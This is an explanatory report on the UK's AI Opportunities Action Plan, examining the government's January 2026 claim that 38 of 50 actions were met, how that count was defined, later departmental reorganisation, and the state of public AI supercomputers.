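# The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan: what the government's count of 38 out of 50 actions means

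## The plan and the progress report

On 29 January 2026 the UK government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for building artificial intelligence in Britain and using it in business and public services. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, wrote the Plan for ministers. It is dated 13 January 2025 and makes 50 numbered recommendations on subjects including supercomputers, visas, copyright law and how civil servants buy software. The count comes from the government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), which calls the recommendations "actions". The government, rather than an outside body, judged which commitments had been met.

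### Who wrote the Plan

Peter Kyle took charge of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as Secretary of State after Labour won the general election of July 2024. DSIT was then responsible for research funding, digital government and AI policy. Kyle called commissioning the Plan "one of my first acts" in his foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Clifford took on the job that July, according to *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament. He was then also chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research.

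Two documents came out on 13 January 2025. Clifford wrote the Plan, which the government published as an independent report and Kyle presented to Parliament. The government response gives ministers' decision on each recommendation, what the government committed to do, and a date. The January 2026 count measures the government against those commitments, which it worded itself, rather than against Clifford's recommendations.

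Clifford has since gone to work for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, described the events in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Officials learned of the job on 31 July 2026 and in August agreed safeguards that would let Clifford stay at ARIA, including a rule to stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The job became public on 2 September. Four days later Clifford decided to give up the ARIA chair, but agreed to stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that MPs wanted to know how officials had cleared the conflict of interest. Their questions were about ARIA. The Plan was about twenty months old by then, and a job that Clifford took in 2026 is weak evidence about advice from 2024. Still, the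 Plan lists Anthropic's London office among the country's strengths, along with those of several competitors, and urges the UK to become "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", meaning the most advanced systems of the day.

### Terms, goals and the argument for spending

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules written by a programmer. To train a model, engineers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. Using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Both stages need computing power, usually called "compute". Most of it is in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of computers and the power supply and cooling to run them. A large data centre can need as much electricity as a town,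 which is why so much of the plan is about land, planning permission and power.

Clifford set the government three goals and gave each its own part of the Plan:

- Invest in the foundations of AI, by which Clifford meant compute, data, skilled people and suitable regulation.
- Push for wider use of AI, with the public sector trying out tools quickly, spreading the ones that work and encouraging private firms to do likewise.
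- Make the UK "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with British companies among the leaders in at least some parts of the industry, so that the country earns money from AI and has a say in its values and safety.

Money limits all three. Clifford noted that the UK is a medium-sized country with tight public finances, so the state should draw in private capital instead of paying for everything itself. He divided the country's future supply of compute, for example, into publicly controlled machines, privately owned data centres on British soil, and capacity abroad that the UK reaches through agreements with friendly countries. The publicly controlled share would almost certainly be the smallest. It is meant to let the government allocate compute quickly, to researchers and start-ups in normal times and to critical services if the market fails.

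Clifford conceded that nobody knows how far AI will advance, but argued that investing now is what the Plan calls an "asymmetric bet". If progress slows, the country would still gain from using existing AI, and would still have the infrastructure and the trained people. If progress continues and the country has no stake in advanced AI, people abroad might make the decisions about its science, technology and work. That loss looks much larger than the loss from investing too much, so on this reasoning it is safer to invest too much than too little. Clifford judged that experts, on balance, expected rapid progress to continue. In support, the Plan says that leading models in 2024 took 10,000 times more computing power to train than those of 2019, a rise of a little over sixfold a year, and that similar growth is likely by 2029.

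The argument holds only if the cost of being wrong in the first case is modest, and Clifford put no number on it. The cost is clearly modest for some recommendations, since a small head-hunting team or a set of guidelines costs little, and trained people keep their value. But computers age fast. Clifford wrote of the need to "run to stand still" on public compute, and a country that has to keep buying machines can end up with expensive ones it does not need. The bet is therefore a better defence of some of the 50 recommendations than of others. Clifford's expectation about the pace of progress has held up well, though, and ministers now talk in far stronger terms than the Plan did. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said Britain is crossing "the threshold into the age of super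 intelligence".

The Plan's estimate that the use of AI could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030 has held up less well. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked for the evidence, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Spencer and Narayan, 2026) records the reply. The figure came from a 2023 report that Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First. The government's newer estimate is £55 billion to £140 billion of additional output in 2030, with a central figure of £120 billion for the adoption of AI. Narayan called these numbers "hugely uncertain". The central figure is less than a third of the Plan's, though the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, because the older one is of "value" and the newer one is of gross value added, a standard measure of output.

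### The 50 recommendations

The recommendations run in order of subject, and most of the government's later programmes trace back to one or two of them.

| Numbers | Subject | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Computing infrastructure | A long-term plan for compute; at least 20 times more capacity in the public AI Research Resource by 2030; "AI Growth Zones" with faster planning approval and power for data centres |
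| 7–13 | Data | At least five valuable public datasets for researchers and firms, as part of a new National Data Library; a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI |
| 14–22 | Talent | A proper measurement of the skills gap; more AI graduates; a scholarship on the scale of the Rhodes; head-hunting and visa routes for researchers from abroad |
| 23–30 | Regulation and safety | Continued support for the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models; new rules on copying works to train AI; funding for regulators and annual reports from them |
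| 31–46 | The government's own use and purchasing | An AI lead for each of the government's policy "missions"; quick trials; simpler purchasing; pay for technical staff at 75% or more of the private rate |
| 47–49 | Business use | A place for AI in the Industrial Strategy; "AI Sector Champions" in key industries; help for small firms and for every region |
| 50 | Homegrown AI | A new government unit to back British companies at the frontier |

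Recommendations 31 to 46 follow a method Clifford called "Scan > Pilot > Scale". Officials first track what AI can do and match it to problems in public services. They then run small, cheap trials and publish the results. Successful trials get central money and senior support to expand, in some cases nationwide. Clifford complained that good uses of AI already existed in government but stayed small and isolated from one another.

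The count of 38 gives every recommendation equal weight, but the recommendations are spread unevenly across Clifford's three goals. The first goal has 30, the second has 19, and the third, which the Plan describes in its most urgent language, has one. Creating a national force in AI companies therefore counts the same as publishing guidelines on government datasets, which is recommendation 9.

The recommendations also differ in how easily anyone can tell whether they have been met. Number 2 has a quantity and a date, so anyone can check in 2030 whether public compute has grown twentyfold. Number 1 has a six-month deadline for a plan, and number 46 has a three-month deadline for officials to find some quick wins. Number 30 is only to "consider" the wider landscape of AI institutions and the potential of the Alan Turing Institute, the national body for AI research, which the government can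 do without changing anything. Others, such as number 43 on buying wisely from AI suppliers, are ongoing practices with no end point.

### What the government published in January 2026

The UK government published the progress report on 29 January 2026 with a link to a public dashboard where readers can look up each of the 50 actions. The report is short, and its three chapters match the Plan's three parts. Each chapter groups results by theme, so readers who want the status of a particular recommendation have to use the dashboard.

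Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, and Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, wrote forewords. Kendall described the 38 actions as "three-quarters of the Plan". Starmer wrote that the government had moved "from ambition to delivery", and highlighted skills courses, AI in hospitals, data centre zones and money for British AI companies. Both said that much remained to be done. Starmer's list for 2026 included building data centres in the new zones, extending public service tools nationwide, and investing through a fund for AI companies that had yet to make most of its investments.

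Some of the work highlighted in the report goes beyond the recommendation it is listed under. Both forewords feature a target of training 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. Clifford's numerical aim for skills was much narrower, at tens of thousands of additional AI professionals. He also made a general request to make lifelong learning ready for AI. The report puts the count of 38 at the front, but its list of achievements is a wider account of the government's AI policy over the year, not a list of those 38 actions.

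### Who is responsible now

Neither signatory is still in post. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 21 July 2026 and abolished DSIT, and that Kendall left the government's technology brief. John Healey was Chancellor by October. The post of technology secretary disappeared with DSIT, and Narayan, until then a junior minister, became the first minister for AI to attend cabinet. He was still in the job on 3 December, when the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) reported a ministerial trip to Mumbai and Delhi.

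DSIT's work on AI was split among several departments. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science, innovation and support for growing firms went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, with Jonathan Reynolds as secretary of state. The Government Digital Service, which builds and runs shared online services, joined the department for culture and media.

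Under that division, the Cabinet Office is the Plan's natural owner because it holds AI strategy, but no single ministry now controls all the programmes that came out of the Plan. Narayan, whose main post is in the Cabinet Office, answered Spencer's question about the £400 billion on behalf of the business department. In the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) database of national AI policies, the entry for the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) still lists DSIT as the responsible body, although an analyst updated it on 30 July, nine days after Burnham abolished the department.

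The same entry describes the Plan as active and as the UK's central AI strategy, which is too generous. In July, an urgent question in the House of Lords on the end of DSIT put the new administration under pressure to explain its strategy and funding for AI and science, according to Saran (2026) in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Burnham responded with a new body, the AI Taskforce. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports to the Prime Minister, while Narayan leads it. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives the taskforce's purpose as directing and carrying out the government's AI strategy. Neither that announcement nor Narayan's statement to Parliament of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), mentions Clifford's Plan. Narayan credited the taskforce with "spearheading"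 the wider work.

Neither document withdraws the Plan, and many of its parts continue. In November, the Department for Work and Pensions told a Labour MP that the government still aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 (Fookes and Western, 2026, *Employment*). The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), which follow from recommendation 48, first appeared under DSIT in June, and officials updated the page on 16 November. The Plan therefore survives as a collection of programmes, some with new money, but ministers no longer take their direction from it.

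The government's emphasis has also moved towards security. In January 2025 Kyle wanted Britain to lead on AI's opportunities as it already had on safety. Narayan's October statement is almost entirely about protection. It covers cyber attacks, tests of new models before release, and what to do when an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) causes serious harm. Healey's Budget package later that month, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), funds British AI companies and chip design, but its first and largest items are for security, beginning with £165 million for defence against biological threats.

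## How an action was counted as met

Each of the 50 actions went through four stages. Clifford made a recommendation, the government responded with a promise, officials set a delivery date, and a year later they gave the action a status on the public dashboard. The government often changed the wording when it wrote its promise, so what officials counted as met in January 2026 was not always what Clifford had asked for.

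### Two actions from start to finish

In recommendation 39, Clifford asked for "a scaling service for successful pilots with senior support and central funding resource". That would be a team with a budget to take an AI tool that works in one council or hospital and spread it to the rest. The UK government agreed in January 2025, but it promised only that DSIT would "scope the development" of such a service, which means working out what one might involve. The promise didn't mention central funding or senior support, and its delivery date was "Update in Autumn 2025". DSIT could therefore keep it by doing some planning and reporting on progress, without creating a service.

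Ministers made a bolder commitment in the opening pages of the same document. They said they intended to accept Clifford's recommendations on adoption "in full", and would start by expanding successful pilots such as Caddy, a project of the government's Incubator for AI. The UK government reported that by January 2026 Minute, a tool that writes up meetings, was supporting 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. Councils were due to get Extract, a planning tool, by the spring. But ministers still listed taking such tools "to a truly national scale" as future work, and their account of the year does not mention a scaling service.

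Recommendation 1 changed in a similar way. Clifford wanted a long-term plan for AI infrastructure within six months, "backed by a 10-year investment commitment". The government agreed, and promised a compute strategy in spring 2025 and "a 10-year roadmap for compute". A roadmap can set out plans without committing money to them. The government did produce a Compute Roadmap, and Feryal Clark, answering for DSIT in July 2025, told Parliament that the latest Spending Review had provided £2 billion for AI up to 2029–30. So the government can fairly say that it kept its promise, although the money it announced covers only about half of the ten years Clifford asked for.

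### What the government agreed to

The UK government marked 47 of the 50 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree". The two were number 13, on a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI, and number 21, on using the immigration system to attract graduates of the best universities for AI. The government gave no verdict on number 24, which concerned reforming the copyright rules for text and data mining (copying and analysing large bodies of works by computer), and noted only that it had launched a consultation. Clark nevertheless told Parliament that the government had "accepted all of its 50 recommendations".

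The government could agree to a recommendation while committing to very little. In 14 of its 50 answers (numbers 7 to 13, 20, 33, 38 to 41 and 44), it promised to explore, scope or consider something. It gave the same answer, word for word, to all six recommendations on the National Data Library. The delivery timelines for 13 actions list just an update, and those for another seven list just "further details". The only deadline for these 20 actions, two-fifths of the Plan, was for publishing information.

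Officials did not always water the recommendations down. In a few cases they promised more than Clifford had requested, as some examples show:

| No. | Clifford's request | The government's promise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Appoint programme directors with "significant autonomy" to allocate public compute | Set out plans for allocating it | Narrower |
| 6 | Agree compute partnerships with like-minded countries | Set out an approach to international collaboration | Narrower |
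| 20 | Establish a head-hunting team for elite AI researchers | Consider how to do so | Narrower |
| 23 | Keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute | Confirm its funding, consult on a law covering the most powerful models, and aim to give the institute a legal basis of its own | Wider |
| 28 | Require all regulators to publish, every year, how they have enabled AI innovation | Request public reports from regulators with significant AI activities | Narrower |
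| 42 | Make shared standards, reusable code and open source compulsory | Commit to open, reusable code "whenever appropriate" | Narrower |
| 46 | Identify some quick wins within three months | Work on five named quick wins, with a date of summer 2025 | Wider |

The promises also overlap, so the 50 actions amount to fewer than 50 separate pieces of work. DSIT said it would deal with recommendations 1, 3, 5 and 6 in its compute strategy, and with recommendations 7 to 12 as it developed the National Data Library. On a literal reading, two publications could meet ten of the 50 actions. The quick wins under recommendation 46 include appointing an AI lead for each government mission, which is also recommendation 31, and piloting an online "AI Knowledge Hub", which is also recommendation 45. The promise on recommendation 44 largely repeats those on 38 and 40.

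Officials sometimes did more than the minimum. On data, the UK government reported that it had published guidelines on preparing its datasets for AI and opened a call for proposals from researchers and industry, both of which go beyond exploring how to take the recommendations forward. On recommendation 21, with which it had only partly agreed, it expanded the visa route for graduates of top universities. But because the promises were worded so softly, it is impossible to tell from a kept promise how much work anyone did.

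### Dates

Eight of the 50 delivery dates fell after the January 2026 count:

- Spring 2026: recommendations 20 (head-hunting) and 29 (tools to check that AI systems work as claimed).
- Autumn 2026: recommendations 16 (diversity), 17 (education pathways), 18 (scholarships) and 22 (fellowships).
- Autumn 2027: recommendation 15 (more AI graduates).
- The 2030–31 financial year: recommendation 2 (a twentyfold increase in public compute).

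An unmet action was therefore not necessarily late. But only eight actions were not yet due, so at least four of the 12 unmet actions had passed their dates. The true number is probably higher, because the UK government said it had already launched the Spärck AI scholarship and created a team to recruit AI specialists, which were two of the eight. If the dashboard lists both as met, at least six of the unmet actions had passed their dates. Some of the dates are loose, however. Recommendations 26 to 28 were due "initially Spring 2025, but continuous thereafter", so it is unclear when they would count as late.

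In January 2026, an action met months late also counted the same as one met on time. The compute strategy, for example, with its plans for allocating public machines under recommendation 3, was due in spring 2025. On 14 July, in reply to a question about that recommendation, Clark said the government would publish its long-term compute plan by the end of the summer.

### The 12 unmet actions

Number 10's data science team built the dashboard, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. The progress report does not name the 12 unmet actions, nor does the text version of the infographic that the UK government published the same day. Lawyers and lobbyists who went through the dashboard identified some of them.

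CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported, a week after the count, that work on reforming the rules on text and data mining was "yet to begin". Lewis Silkin also found no work on this reform, and said the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Its other example of an unmet recommendation was regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a company can test a product under adjusted rules. The government was still working on those with regulators, which suggests that recommendation 27 was not counted as met. CMS supports that reading, since it expected the government's concerns for 2026 to include sandboxes and faster use of AI in "priority sectors", which are the two halves of recommendation 27.

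The Plan has eight recommendations under regulation, safety and assurance, numbers 23 to 30. If Lewis Silkin's "half" refers to those eight, four were unmet, namely 24, 27 and two of the other six. Only number 29 had a deadline still to come, so at least three of the four were past their first deadline.

techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK’s AI Opportunities Action* (2026) gives the technology industry's view, from its main trade body. techUK did not number the unmet actions, but wrote that many of those closest to practical results were "continuing to progress". It mentioned taking AI pilots nationwide, making AI part of everyday public services, helping small firms and settling uncertainty about regulation. Taking pilots nationwide sounds very like recommendation 39. If so, officials did not regard a promise to "scope" the scaling service as enough, or had not yet kept even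 that.

| Action | Position in early 2026 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24: reform of text and data mining rules | Not begun | Strong: two law firms reported it |
| 27: AI in priority sectors, and sandboxes | In progress | Good: one firm described it as unfinished, and the other's account fits |
| Two from 23, 25, 26, 28, 29 and 30 | Not met | Fair: it follows from "half", if the firm counted these eight |
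| 39: a service to scale up pilots | In progress | Moderate: it matches techUK's description |
| 49: AI adoption across the whole country | In progress | Weak: techUK's point about small firms may refer to it |
| Six others | Not met | These accounts do not identify them |

The same accounts suggest that the dashboard has at least three statuses: met, under way and not begun. The phrases "continuing to progress" and "yet to begin" are the commentators', and the government's own labels may differ.

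### The recommendation or the promise

Ministers have described the count in ways that mean different things. The progress report's introduction says the UK government has "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions", which is a claim about its own promises. Kendall's foreword shortened this to "met 38 of the 50 actions". In May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that "75% of it has been delivered", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary debates. Someone who heard only Narayan would reasonably think that three-quarters of what Clifford asked for now exists.

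Neither the progress report nor the UK government's introductory page for the dashboard defines "met". Judging by the official wording, an action probably counted as met if the government had done what it promised, but individual actions fit that test less neatly.

Recommendation 24 is the clearest exception. The government's response to it consisted only of a consultation, with a delivery date of the end of 2024, so officials had done everything in that response before Clifford's Plan came out. If "met" meant only that the government had done what it said it would, recommendation 24 would have been met from the first day. Instead, the dashboard reportedly listed the reform as not begun, a status based on what Clifford wanted.

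The two can be reconciled. The government never agreed to recommendation 24, so officials may have thought there was no commitment to meet and described the state of the reform itself. That rule is sensible, but it isn't obvious from the response, which gives the consultation its own entry and date like any other promise.

Recommendation 27 needs a different explanation, because the government did agree to it. It promised that officials would identify priority sectors, work with regulators to find suitable initiatives, and give an update by summer 2025. By January 2026 the regulators for medicines and for financial services each had a sandbox, and the government had called for evidence on a third that would cover the whole economy. That looks close to what it had promised, yet Lewis Silkin's account lists the action as unfinished. In both cases officials seem to have judged themselves more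 strictly than the promise required.

In recommendation 28, Clifford wanted the government to *require* annual publications from regulators, but the government promised only to *request* them. Kendall wrote to 19 regulators on 28 January 2026, asking them to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI, as Narayan later confirmed in a written answer. The same day, Kendall announced in a speech in London that three-quarters of the Plan was complete. MLex noted in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026) that it was unclear whether the government was counting any of the requirements for regulators. The letters go most of the way to keeping the government's promise but fall well short of the recommendation, since regulators had still to publish the plans and begin annual reporting. The timing is also awkward, because if the action is among the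 38, the government met it with letters sent the day before the dashboard appeared.

Recommendation 23 would test the opposite case, where the government promised more than Clifford requested. He asked for continued support for the AI Safety Institute, and it got £240 million. Under the same recommendation, the government also promised to consult on a law for the most powerful AI models, although Lewis Silkin wrote that stronger AI legislation was not among the previous year's commitments. In May 2026 the Liberal Democrat spokesperson was still asking in the Commons where the AI bill was. If the dashboard counts recommendation 23 as met, officials judged it by Clifford's request and disregarded the part of their own promise that they had not kept.

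For many actions the choice of test hardly matters, because Clifford himself asked the government to set something up. Recommendation 4 was to establish AI Growth Zones, and the government designated five. Recommendation 48 was to appoint AI Sector Champions, and it appointed eight. Recommendation 50 was to create a unit to back British AI companies, which it did, although the unit's next phase, with up to £500 million in funding, would not begin until April 2026. The government could accurately count all three as met under either test, even though most of the zones' data centres had yet to be built and the unit had yet to invest most of its money.

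Most likely, officials usually counted an action as met when the government had done what it promised, but made exceptions in a few cases, most obviously copyright reform, where calling the action met would have looked absurd. The count of 38 therefore depends less on promises that were easy to keep than it first appears, but it is also hard to interpret, because nobody outside government can tell which test an action passed.

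### The government's case, and later counts

Ministers have defended the count mainly by pointing to its openness. In its January 2025 response, the government said Kyle had set up an AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT to track delivery and report to the technology secretary. The dashboard made at least some of that tracking public. Narayan told the Commons in May 2026 that the government had built it so that people across the country "can follow progress on the plan".

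It is fair to judge ministers by what they promised rather than what Clifford recommended, since he was only an adviser. Governments often accept an outside adviser's recommendations and then stop mentioning them, but this one published a status for every action, including the embarrassing ones. The weakness of the count is its lack of independence. DSIT led the work, wrote most of the promises and published the count, and the data team came from the Prime Minister's office.

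The count does not seem to have changed since January. The 75% Narayan gave in May is the January figure, rounded (38 out of 50 is 76%), and it appears to be the latest a minister has given. The UK government's page for the dashboard lists no updates since it was published, although officials could have changed the dashboard without recording it there. The Cabinet Office gave no count of the 50 actions in July, when it announced the taskforce that now runs AI strategy.

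By December 2026, six of the eight later delivery dates had arrived. The remaining two were autumn 2027 for the graduates and 2030–31 for the expansion of public compute. A new count would be more informative than the first, because nearly every unmet action would now be late.

### What others made of the figure

techUK was friendly to the Plan from the start, which gives its reservations some weight. It accepted that the government had met 38 commitments and praised the progress on foundations: planning for compute, designating growth zones, skills programmes and new bodies. Its doubt was about what comes next. Success, it argued, will depend less on how many actions the government completes "on paper" than on whether businesses and public services use AI widely. It pointed to the government's own research, out the same week, which found that firms were taking up AI cautiously and mostly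 in narrow, off-the-shelf uses.

Lewis Silkin graded the result "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus". It praised the use of AI on a third of the NHS's chest X-rays but was disappointed by regulation. It blamed the shortage of binding law on what it calls the "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulating AI makes other governments hesitate.

City AM's *Ambition and delivery are not aligned* (2026) appeared on the Plan's anniversary, two weeks before the count. The headline is from Ben Pritchard, who said that a lack of available electricity was the main thing holding back growth. His company supplies power to data centres, so he has an obvious interest in that diagnosis. City AM itself was more positive on one measure, judging the Plan a success in terms of money invested.

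Actions are easier to count than uses of AI, and the government has better records of them. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) reproduces an answer from February 2026 in which the DSIT minister Ian Murray said there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool", though he added that work under the Plan was improving matters. The figures in the UK government's infographic help only a little, because only some concern particular programmes. Others, such as the 185 British technology start-ups worth over a billion dollars, describe the whole industry, and the government did not connect them to any of the 50 actions.

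DSIT also reports to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, whose MPs examine how departments spend money. The committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) is an update from Emran Mian, DSIT's top official, on six of the committee's own recommendations about AI in government. DSIT had completed one, about two months late, and had postponed the other five. Work on how departments buy AI, for example, moved from January to September 2026. Mian attributed the delays partly to reorganisation and the time needed to find staff.

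These are the committee's recommendations rather than Clifford's, so they do not change the count of 38, though the two sets overlap in subject. In January Starmer's foreword had listed faster procurement among the year's achievements, and recommendation 38 asks for a quicker way to buy AI. The MPs got a revised date and a reason for each delay, which a total of met actions cannot provide.

### How an outside body counted the American plan

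The United States published its own AI Action Plan in July 2025, with 103 recommendations, and in that case researchers outside the government did the counting. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from a research institute in Washington, sorted the recommendations by what it could verify from public evidence on 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 |
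| Partially implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The American count of 7 out of 103 comes to 7%, against the UK government's 76%, after a little over a year in each case. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two counts treat partly finished work. The two plans also ask for different things, and some American work may be secret, particularly on security, so the figures don't show that Britain did ten times better.

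The American plan called for better access to computing power and a financial market where buyers could purchase computing time for immediate or later delivery. A federal programme had given more than 600 research teams access, but the Wilson Center found no sign of a federal market, so it did not treat the recommendation as complete. By the same standard, Britain's recommendation 1 would probably be "partially implemented", because the government produced the roadmap without the ten-year investment commitment.

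The Wilson Center also found that the American record was strongest on recommendations a department could meet by issuing a document, and weaker on those that depended on construction, money or other organisations. techUK saw much the same pattern in Britain. The American audit has a category for half-finished work, whereas the British headline figure divides the 50 actions only into 38 met and 12 not met.

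## Public supercomputers for AI research

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a small group of publicly funded supercomputers that researchers and companies can use for free. Each one links hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit the arithmetic of AI models. Recommendation 2 would expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. Four related recommendations cover long-term planning (number 1), deciding who gets time on the machines (3), security and energy (5), and access to supercomputers abroad (6).

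### Why Clifford wanted public machines

Clifford expected most of the country's compute to be private. But a private data centre serves whoever pays, so a university group would have to bid against AI companies for the same chips. The government can choose who uses a public machine. Clifford also wrote in the Plan that powerful computers help attract researchers and entrepreneurs, and that people who build and run them in Britain gain experience that future industries will need. Agreements with other countries would give researchers access to types of machine that the UK lacks.

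The government answered recommendation 1 with DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published on 17 July, four days after Clifford's six-month deadline. It commits up to £2 billion by 2030, including over £1 billion for the AIRR and up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. DSIT also justified the spending on the grounds that existing public systems were routinely oversubscribed. Most would reach the end of their working lives within 18 months, so some of the new money replaces old machines.

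DSIT planned to combine supercomputers with rented cloud capacity. Training a large model needs a supercomputer because the chips must constantly exchange data. Cloud services suit inference and sudden peaks in demand. DSIT wanted the capacity to be in the UK so that the government could direct it and protect sensitive data. Having the machines in the UK gives ministers control over who uses them but not over the supply of chips, which come from American companies. techUK welcomed the Roadmap's direction but wanted more detail on how DSIT would bring together the people, technology and management it described.

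### How researchers and firms get time

Most newcomers use the Gateway route, which is open to researchers in universities, companies and other organisations in the UK. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, gives the rules in its guide *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Applicants describe their project on an online portal and can request up to 10,000 GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, so 10,000 GPU-hours equals about five chips running non-stop for three months.

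A member of a joint team from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) reads each application and considers whether the use of AI is new, what the project will produce, and whether it supports government priorities. The team then sorts applications into three tiers. It gives computing time to the top tier first, with priority for people who have never used the AIRR, and draws lots if there isn't enough for everyone. Applications in the middle tier may get what remains. The team makes awards every fortnight, and successful applicants can expect to start about a month after applying.

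Subsidy law also limits the share of a company's eligible project costs that the free computing can cover. For a small firm, the limit is 70% for industrial research and 45% for work closer to a finished product. For a large company doing the same late-stage work, it is 25%. The company must pay the rest itself, and the award includes no cash.

Larger projects have had other routes. Startup Networks published UKRI's notice for the Innovator route and a call for research in priority sciences such as nuclear fusion and medicine. The last column of the table below converts each award into the number of chips it could keep running continuously for the whole period.

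| Route | GPU-hours | Period | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | 6 months | 46 to 228 |

In recommendation 3, Clifford proposed programme directors who would quickly give large amounts of computing time to a few projects of national importance, because compute has little effect if it is spread thinly. DSIT agreed with the reasoning and promised "big bets over small wins", but its Roadmap does not mention such directors. Instead it describes a general track, a track for priority science, and reserved capacity for the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit. Those two bodies decide how to use their shares, so they have much of the autonomy Clifford wanted, although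 neither was set up to direct research across the sciences.

Even the largest award in the table provides about 4% of the main machine, Isambard-AI, for six months. That is enough for serious research, but not to attempt the kind of model that leading AI companies build.

### What was running by late 2026

By December 2026, two AIRR supercomputers were available to researchers, one in Bristol and one in Cambridge. The government had promised more, though some of it was not yet due.

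| Project | Promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Launch in 2025 | Running since July 2025 |
| Cambridge expansion | Six times the capacity by spring 2026 | New machine, Zenith, launched in June 2026 |
| Cloud capacity | Up to £250 million | Call for access in July 2026; not part of the Gateway route |
| Edinburgh national supercomputer | In service in early 2027 | Supplier not yet chosen; service expected in early 2028 |

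Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. In its first year it supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, more than its operators had expected. The progress report presents the launch as an achievement of the Plan's first year. But builders were already working on the machine in July 2024, six months before the Plan came out, according to a ministerial answer in Spencer and Narayan.

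Cambridge already had Dawn, a smaller machine with 1,024 Intel chips. The government put £36 million into the expansion, as insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reported. The new machine, Zenith, uses AMD chips and officially launched in June, more or less on time. New Gateway applicants had to wait until 15 October, when UKRI added Zenith to that route.

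Cambridge University Hospitals noted that Zenith replaced Dawn, so Cambridge now has six times its old capacity rather than seven. Clifford had asked for a range of hardware suppliers so that the country would not depend on one company. The switch to Zenith also replaced Intel with AMD, so the AIRR still uses AI chips from two makers.

The cloud project is harder to judge. DSIT had planned to start buying cloud capacity in 2025, and by January 2026 the government had "earmarked" up to £250 million for it. On 17 July, officials added a call for cloud access to the programme's web page, *AI Research Resource* (2026), but the page still described the AIRR as two supercomputers.

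### The delay in Edinburgh

The Edinburgh supercomputer is a national service separate from the AIRR. It will run AI models and the simulations that climate scientists, engineers and physicists rely on. Clifford left this kind of computing out of his review, apart from urging the government to settle its plans soon.

Procurement of the machine began at the end of July 2026, according to the autumn newsletter of EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh that will host it (EPCC, 2026). EPCC expects to announce a supplier in early 2027. The service should start in the first quarter of 2028, about a year later than promised in the Roadmap. The room for it is being built on schedule and will have 24 megawatts of power for the computer alone. By comparison, Edinburgh Airport uses about 1.7 megawatts on average, according to EPCC's director, Mark Parsons.

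The delay matters more because UKRI decided to close the existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, over 12 months before its replacement arrives, a decision Parsons called inexplicable. EPCC gives the closure date as November 2026. Until the new machine arrives, scientists will have smaller university systems but no national machine of this kind. In the Roadmap, DSIT had promised stable funding to prevent "cliff-edges" and said the new machine would maintain scientists' access to advanced simulation.

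### Twenty times what?

Clifford did not state a starting figure for the twentyfold expansion. DSIT supplied one six months later, when it set a target of 420 exaFLOPs by 2030, up from 21 in 2025. An exaFLOP here means a billion billion calculations per second. The UK government has also published a figure of 2 exaFLOPs for 2024. The choice of baseline makes a large difference:

- From the 2025 level, the target is 420 ÷ 21 = 20 times.
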